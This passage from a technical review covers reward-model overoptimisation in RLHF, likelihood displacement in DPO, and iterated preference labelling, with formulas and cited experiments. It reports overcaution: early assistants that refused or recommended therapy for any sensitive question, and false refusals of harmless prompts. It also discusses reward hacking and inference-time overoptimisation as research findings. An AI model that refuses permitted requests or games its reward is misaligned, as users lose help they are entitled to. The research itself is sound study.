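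### Why noise alone does not make the gold reward fall

Any imperfect score is partly luck. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. Answers with very high scores then tend to be both good and lucky, so they are worse than their scores suggest. This is regressional Goodhart, one of four types in a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero, the average gold reward of answers with proxy score $s$ is

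$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, answers with a proxy reward of 4 have an average gold reward of 2, and answers with a proxy reward of 6 have an average gold reward of 3. The fraction, here one half, is always positive, so the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. This kind of noise shrinks the gains but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues observed losses, so their proxy must have a different kind of noise or some other flaw.

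*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied other kinds of noise. If the noise is independent of quality and has light tails, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, selecting for higher scores raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the noise has much heavier tails than quality does, the top scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the average quality of the top-scoring answers falls back to where it started. Independent noise can therefore produce a decline, but in the limit it only cancels the gains, whereas Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually fall below the starting level.

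Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and with one of them they scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original model and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Rare, extreme errors therefore seem an unlikely cause of the decline, at least in models like these. Kwa and colleagues are more doubtful of the independence assumption, because a reward model's errors probably depend on what the answer is like.

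Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so even when extra length no longer helps. They link the coefficient $b$ to this effect, and they link its fall in larger reward models to greater robustness. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

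Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how errors about the best answers can produce such a curve. In their model, the proxy ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the top ones. If it reverses the top half, a middling answer gets the highest score. The answer selected by best-of-n then beats, on average, 50% of the policy's ordinary answers at $n = 1$, 66% at $n = 4$, 59% at $n = 10$ and 51% at $n = 100$. A few samples weed out the bad answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. With more samples, the choice is increasingly among good answers, which it ranks backwards. Zhang and colleagues also found that as $n$ grows, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon does almost as well as a perfect one.

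*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-n by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, in the spirit of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommend. It trains a predictor to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers, then uses the predictor's errors to identify unfamiliar ones. The quality of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the modified version kept improving. This is what one would expect if unfamiliar answers cause the decline.

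However, an imperfect proxy does not always produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer, which is harmless because it only shifts the zero point. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

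They also present a theorem that best-of-n allows at most one turning point, but the theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.09 for one sample, 0.70 for 20, 0.10 for 1,000 and almost 1 for 100,000. A developer could predict the shape of the curve only by knowing how true quality varies among answers with very high proxy scores, which are rare in ordinary samples.

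### How much a set of comparisons can buy

The missing trend for the amount of data got a theoretical answer in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much gold reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. They prove that

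$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, and a standard inequality shows that moving $K$ nats away from it gains at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimising this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh had already derived this bound under a more general assumption about the tails of the reward.

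The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Choosing any other answer gains nothing on average, because the comparisons contain no information about it. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ answers with normally distributed rewards, and the expected maximum of $N$ such rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

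Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this limit. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives their full order. The policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best one. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the policy's gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $K$ and the amount of data are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well, given enough data.

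Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any $n$.

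For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Replacing $\sqrt{\log M}$ with $\sqrt{M}$ lowered this to 80%, and replacing it with $M$ lowered it to 57%. The result was similar when the sampled answers were reweighted according to the formula for the ideal policy, and when added noise changed a third of the labels. Across all settings, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit explained at least 94.7% of the variation.

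The experiments clearly show that returns diminish very fast, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. Each fit uses only ten proxies, and $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better.

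When data are the limit, doubling $M$ from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 2.7%. Raising it by 41% would require squaring the number of comparisons, to 90 billion. These percentages are for the pure $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule. The constant in the fitted curves changes them, and so does $p$. For example, if one compared answer in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, doubling the data raises the theoretical limit by about 5%.

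### A ceiling without a decline

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. Their model supports the recommendation, since divergence beyond that point can't raise the ceiling on gold reward. But overoptimisation can't occur in the model. The proxy in their proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected gold reward. Raising $K$ only adds policies to choose from, so the gold reward of the best one rises and then levels off, without ever falling.

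A trained reward model has no such guarantee. It can be confidently wrong about answers far from its data, and Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline depends on those errors. The fits don't cover the decline either, because they use only the peak of each curve.

Mroueh obtains a bound with a falling term by assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward more and more as the policy moves away from its starting point. His bound is the square root of one KL divergence minus a multiple of another, which resembles the best-of-n formula. The assumption is plausible and agrees with what Gao and colleagues measured, but it amounts to assuming the decline. Nobody has yet derived the size of $b$ from the comparisons and the network trained on them.

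These experiments also differ from RLHF as developers practise it. Aouad and colleagues selected from fixed pools of answers without training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues trained policies but also used a reward model as the judge. Their gold reward leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

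### An average score

Even where the law holds exactly, it predicts only the gold reward averaged over many prompts. It has no variable for length, tone or honesty, so the same curve could describe a policy that becomes long-winded or one that becomes flattering. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, a tendency they could not have predicted from the law's coefficients.

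Single prompts don't follow the curve either. One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" (gold score 0.48). From 100, it picked a description of a tornado (−0.34). From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles (0.55), which scored higher than the sponge.

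## Direct preference optimisation: a method derived from theory that behaved unexpectedly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, is the clearest case of a training method that researchers derived from the theory of RLHF. The derivation is correct, but DPO often makes a model less likely to give the answers that labellers chose, an effect its inventors did not predict.

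### From the ideal policy to a loss

DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse and reads a score off the policy. The implicit score of an answer is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive if the policy gives the answer more often than the reference model does. DPO then puts these implicit scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

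$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The two logarithms measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin, and $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability that a labeller would choose $y_w$. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training makes the chosen answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must move further from the reference model to reach the same loss.

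*Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that this substitution doesn't limit which scores can be represented, because every possible set of scores, apart from each prompt's arbitrary zero point, is the implicit score of some policy. With perfect data and a perfect search, DPO therefore finds the same policy as RLHF.

Each training step follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ minus the gradient of $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, with a larger weight on pairs that the implicit scores put in the wrong order. The paper describes this as raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

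DPO's first results were good. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's summaries, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. DPO was also much simpler to run, and many developers of open models adopted it.

### How both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

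For example, suppose a model can answer a question with "No" (60%), "Never" (20%) or "Yes" (20%), and labellers prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose also that training can change only one number, $t$, which measures how agreeable the model is. Raising $t$ from 0 multiplies the weight of "Yes" by $e^{2t}$, that of "No" by $e^{-t}$ and that of "Never" by $e^{-2t}$. "No" is the milder refusal, so raising $t$ improves its odds against "Never", and DPO raises $t$. At $t = 1$ the probabilities are:

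| Answer | Before training | After training | Another policy with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 60% | 13% | 71% |
| Never (rejected) | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 20% | 86% | 20% |

With $\beta = 1$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. The policy in the last column has the same loss, because its odds of "No" against "Never" are the same. However, this model can't reach that policy by changing $t$.

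The inventors' description of a training step overlooks this kind of interaction. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on one pair changes the log-probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

If the two gradients overlap enough, the second term is larger and the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the example, the terms start at 0.16 and 0.56. If each answer had its own adjustable weight, a training step on one pair would always raise the probability of the chosen answer, but in a neural network all answers share the same weights.

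Razin and colleagues observed the effect in real models with training that was almost as simple. They trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, which ruled out earlier explanations based on long answers or conflicts between examples. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as lower-case "yes".

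### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same team then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The team always ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

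For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pairs resembled "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues derived a measure of this similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

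$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, which they are not, so the researchers tested the prediction. They computed the scores on a public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, before any DPO training, then trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs with increasing scores. In every model, chosen answers lost more probability in the groups with higher scores and gained probability in those with low scores. An earlier suggestion, counting the edits that separate the two texts, did not identify the harmful pairs.

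In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest scores, after a correction for length. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate, while training only on the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised it.

### Most wrong rankings stay wrong

Even when training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, the chosen answer may remain less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most chat models they tested, including some trained with reinforcement learning, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

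They compared this with the accuracy of the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$ if a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefers the chosen answer. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly after an adjustment for length, while the ideal policy would have ranked 98% correctly at a typical $\beta$. Across four models, the gap was between 19 and 59 percentage points. The ideal figures are approximate because calculating them requires the true share of labellers who prefer each chosen answer, and a dataset has at best a few votes per pair.

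DPO's loss explains much of the gap. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, a modest difference between two long answers, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and found that at the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening margins on pairs already in the right order.

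A model with low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily write badly, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose with the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's), but later it kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* ended by asking how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and whether a slight late decline in one of the paper's curves was an example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) investigated these questions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Pythia models of three sizes, seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. The losses were DPO; SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough; and IPO, which penalises any distance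 from a fixed target margin.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a small $\beta$ often had their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO and the largest model were less prone to the decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in the same distance fitted about as well, so this is weak evidence for a common mechanism. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit scores predicted the win rate well.

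These experiments also suggest that displacement is not always harmful. The reference model had learned to imitate the chosen answers, so almost any change from it made those answers less likely on average. Win rates at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only later. Preventing all displacement might therefore also prevent the improvement.

### Repairs

The most common fix adds an imitation term to the loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop, but filtering the data by CHES score raised refusals more. Filtering discards most of the data, however, and the drop returned when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

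Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested which problems remain when the imitation term is used. He trained a model with 4 billion parameters on preferences about financial filings, using eight random seeds and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The chosen answers kept roughly their original probability, and over 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from filings and fell by 3.5 points at writing structured tool calls. It fell by 30 points on a third task, which required the model to reply with one of five category labels. The preference data contained no examples of that task, and most of the chosen answers were long pieces of analysis. Yuan ran no comparison without the imitation term, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that keeping the chosen answers likely is not enough to protect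 a model's other abilities.

Other repairs change the loss or how the data is used. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but uses them for supervised fine-tuning, and reports better results than two earlier repairs, including the imitation term.

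There is little independent evidence for such gains. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds. Ordinary DPO solved 49.8% of the problems. DPOP, a version designed to stop the probability of chosen answers from falling, solved 53.6%, but neither this gain nor any other remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five seeds are too few to rule out a real improvement of that size. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for direct methods.

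### What failed

These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact minimum of the loss when the policy can express any distribution and the comparisons determine all the scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a unique optimum exists in an idealised setting, where comparisons come from a distribution over a finite set of answers.

Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many different policies can minimise the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better and nobody judges the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss, whether it gives each of them 50% or gives nearly all the probability to the third. Most pairs have only one label, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points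 out that the loss can then keep falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

The assumption about what the policy can express also matters, even with unlimited, noise-free data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three equally likely answers worth 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, and it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes the first more likely. At $\beta = 2$, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Reinforcement learning on the true scores would move the number the other way, because it takes account of how the change affects all three answers.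 However, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that DPO can outperform RLHF when it is the reward model that can't express the true scores.

These broken assumptions explain how a policy that minimises the loss can be bad. In practice, the more serious mistake was to infer the training path from the optimum. Chen and colleagues' runs reached their lowest validation loss far from the ideal policy, so the ideal policy's properties were a poor guide to the model a developer would keep. The theorem concerns only the optimum, so it never supported the claim that each training step makes the chosen answer more likely.

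Razin and colleagues' analysis does concern the path, and it correctly predicted which pairs would make chosen answers less likely. It is much less informative about which answers become more likely instead. The researchers could tell that the refusal experiment had gone wrong because answers to unsafe requests are easy to sort into refusals and compliance, but they say that the kinds of answers that become more likely are, in general, difficult to describe.

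## Repeated rounds of labelling: longer answers, refusals and less variety

DPO can move probability to answers that appear in no preference pair, and a fixed dataset does not show when this happens. Developers of large chat models therefore usually collect labels in rounds. Labellers compare answers from the current model, developers retrain the reward model and the policy, and labellers then compare answers from the new policy. This lets developers find and correct the reward model's mistakes about the latest answers. However, the labellers' own tastes also enter the data in every round, and more rounds do not remove them.

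### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose one to continue from. They chose the more helpful and honest reply when asking for help, and the more harmful one when red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour).

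| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Each week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models on the combined data and new policies instead of continuing with the previous ones. The team also served several versions of the model at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, which would limit what the crowdworkers could compare.

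Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons are better or merely more numerous by training two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 from each row of the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The source of the comparisons therefore matters, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, because a third of the second policy's comparisons came from best-of-n sampling.

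Meta used the same kind of loop on a larger scale for the chat version of *Llama 2* (2023), an open model. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, V1 to V5. It trained most of them with rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning the model on answers picked by best-of-n, and added PPO only at the end.

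At first, each version learned only from answers generated by the previous version. V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, although the model was improving overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. It did not investigate the cause, but few of V2's highest-scoring answers may have been rhyming poems, leaving V3 with few examples to learn from.

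Labels also become less informative as the answers improve. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated one "negligibly better" or were unsure. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the initial model's replies and 67% of choices between replies from the RLHF models.

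Meta checked for overoptimisation by also scoring its models with a second reward model, trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. A run without the updates would have tested this, but Meta does not report one.

### How refusals spread

Earlier in Anthropic's project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This made them much less useful.

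Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how they collected the red-teaming data. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply, while the reward model learned to prefer the other. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, especially after the first turn. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. A policy can also learn to refuse sensitive requests more easily than it can learn to be helpful.

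The scores fitted this account. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's replies scored near the top of the range found in the training comparisons, while on helpfulness prompts they scored well within it. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the worst, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They did not test this change, so the scores support the explanation well, but no experiment has tested it directly.

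Meta avoided this problem by asking annotators to choose the safer answer, but its models still refused some harmless requests. To measure the effect of safety data, it trained six versions of a model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score hardly changed. The rate of false refusals rose with the amount of safety data, reaching about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The average score therefore showed little about how the model treated unusual but legitimate requests.

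Another of Meta's safety techniques could increase refusals on harmless prompts. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. On some harmful prompts, this replaced good answers with vague warnings. Meta therefore used the technique only on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and only where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta also removed overly apologetic responses from its data for Llama 3, though it is unclear whether this included the preference data.

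### Why fresh labels help

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical reason to label the latest policy's answers. Represent each answer by a list of numerical features, and let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of those features for answers drawn from a policy $\pi$. The coverage of the ideal policy $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

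$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$$

This means that in every direction, the features of the ideal policy's answers have at most $C$ times the variance of the features of $\pi$'s answers. If $C$ is large, answers drawn from $\pi$ rarely differ from each other in some respect that matters for the ideal policy, so labelling pairs of them gives little information about that respect.

Suppose we want the trained policy's parameters to be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal ones. If labellers see only the initial policy's answers, this takes at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. If each batch comes from the latest policy, about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough, each with the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $R$ is the maximum distance between the initial and ideal parameters. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon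 = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and minor factors, the first method needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs four rounds of 1,600. Both need a first batch of about $C$ comparisons to learn anything useful. After that, the second method collects answers from a policy closer to the ideal one, so they have better coverage and the next batch is more informative.

In the earlier example of an overrated answer, only about one pair in 500 from the reference model compares the terrible answer with an ordinary one. After optimisation with $\beta = 1$, over a fifth of new pairs do, and labellers would soon expose the error. With $\beta = 0.5$, most new pairs contain the terrible answer twice, and only about 8% compare it with an ordinary one. A policy that has lost its variety produces few useful pairs to label, which is a good reason to serve several versions of a model at once, as Anthropic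 did.

The proof by Kim and colleagues assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy is linear in known features, and that the labels follow the true preferences. If the labels follow something else, the policy converges to that instead. So if labellers favour long answers for their length alone, the policy will learn that preference more accurately with more rounds.

The loop can also destroy variety if developers measure the KL penalty from the wrong model. Kim and colleagues consider what happens when the reference model in each round is the policy from the round before. With the same scores and perfect optimisation every time, the policy after $K$ rounds is

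$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the ideal policy for a penalty weight of $\beta/K$, so each round weakens the penalty. In the pumpkin example with $\beta = 1$, the blunt answer's probability rises from 10% to 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. If every round uses the original reference model, the probability stays at 45%.

### Overoptimisation across four rounds

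Theory does not establish how well the loop works when the reward model is a network that makes mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a reward model replaced the human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Most settings were run with eight random seeds.

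In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances when each new policy started from the supervised fine-tuned model. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This also gave it more data, but training it on only the latest comparisons still did much better than the first round, so fresh labels helped even without extra data. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

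The results depended heavily on where each policy started. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which made the policy's answers too predictable for further training to explore alternatives. Starting each policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting from the supervised model was more reliable, although it discards whatever the policy had learned.

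These experiments test whether repeated rounds of labelling can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts labellers' preferences. The simulated labeller is right by definition, so the experiments can't test what happens when labellers misjudge the answers.

### Longer answers

Repeated rounds of labelling can reinforce labellers' preference for long answers. A long answer may be better because it contains more information, or it may only look more thorough. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues investigated how much of the reward gained by RLHF came from length.

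Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. Suppose short answers score 1 on average and long ones score 2. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though answers of a given length are no better than before. If the policy had learned to write better answers, the scores within each group would have risen too. Across three sets of tasks, they found that most of the gain in reward came from the shift to longer answers.

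They then trained policies with a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF over the supervised fine-tuned model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the reward contained no other information about quality. But a language model judged these comparisons and may have been biased towards long answers, so the result does not show that people would have been equally satisfied.

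The researchers also tried several ways to limit length, and concluded that the main source of the problem was the reward models, which had learned a bias towards length from the preference data and gave length too much weight. A small $\beta$ magnifies even a slight bias. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the ideal policy at OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 23,000. A preference for answers that agree with the user could affect the policy in the same way.

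Length is easy to measure, so developers can correct for a bias toward longer answers once they know about it. One method, mentioned by Wolf and colleagues, separates the part of the reward that reflects length from the part that reflects content. It is harder to tell how much this bias lengthens any commercial model's answers. The average answer had 88 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 234 in Meta's, but the two companies used different prompts, models and instructions, so the difference is weak evidence of RLHF's effect.

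### Less variety

Chat models also tend to vary their answers less than base models do when asked the same thing repeatedly. Researchers call an extreme form of this mode collapse. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of models that will not write unrhymed poetry, which is almost the opposite of the fault in Meta's V3.

Meta's sampling experiments give indirect evidence that the model's answers became less varied. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and a temperature of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged. When Meta drew between 10 and 100 answers from an RLHF version of Llama 2 and kept the one with the highest reward, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3. Meta had to readjust the temperature as training progressed. This suggests that the trained model's ordinary answers had become too similar for sampling to find high-reward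 answers efficiently.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two stages of training more directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tested models after supervised fine-tuning and again after RLHF, on summarisation and on following instructions. The RLHF models did better than the supervised models on prompts unlike those in training, and their advantage grew as the prompts became less like the training data. But their answers were much less varied by several measures, including wording and meaning.

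*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on the labellers' taste for familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. The paper represents this by adding a term to the true reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

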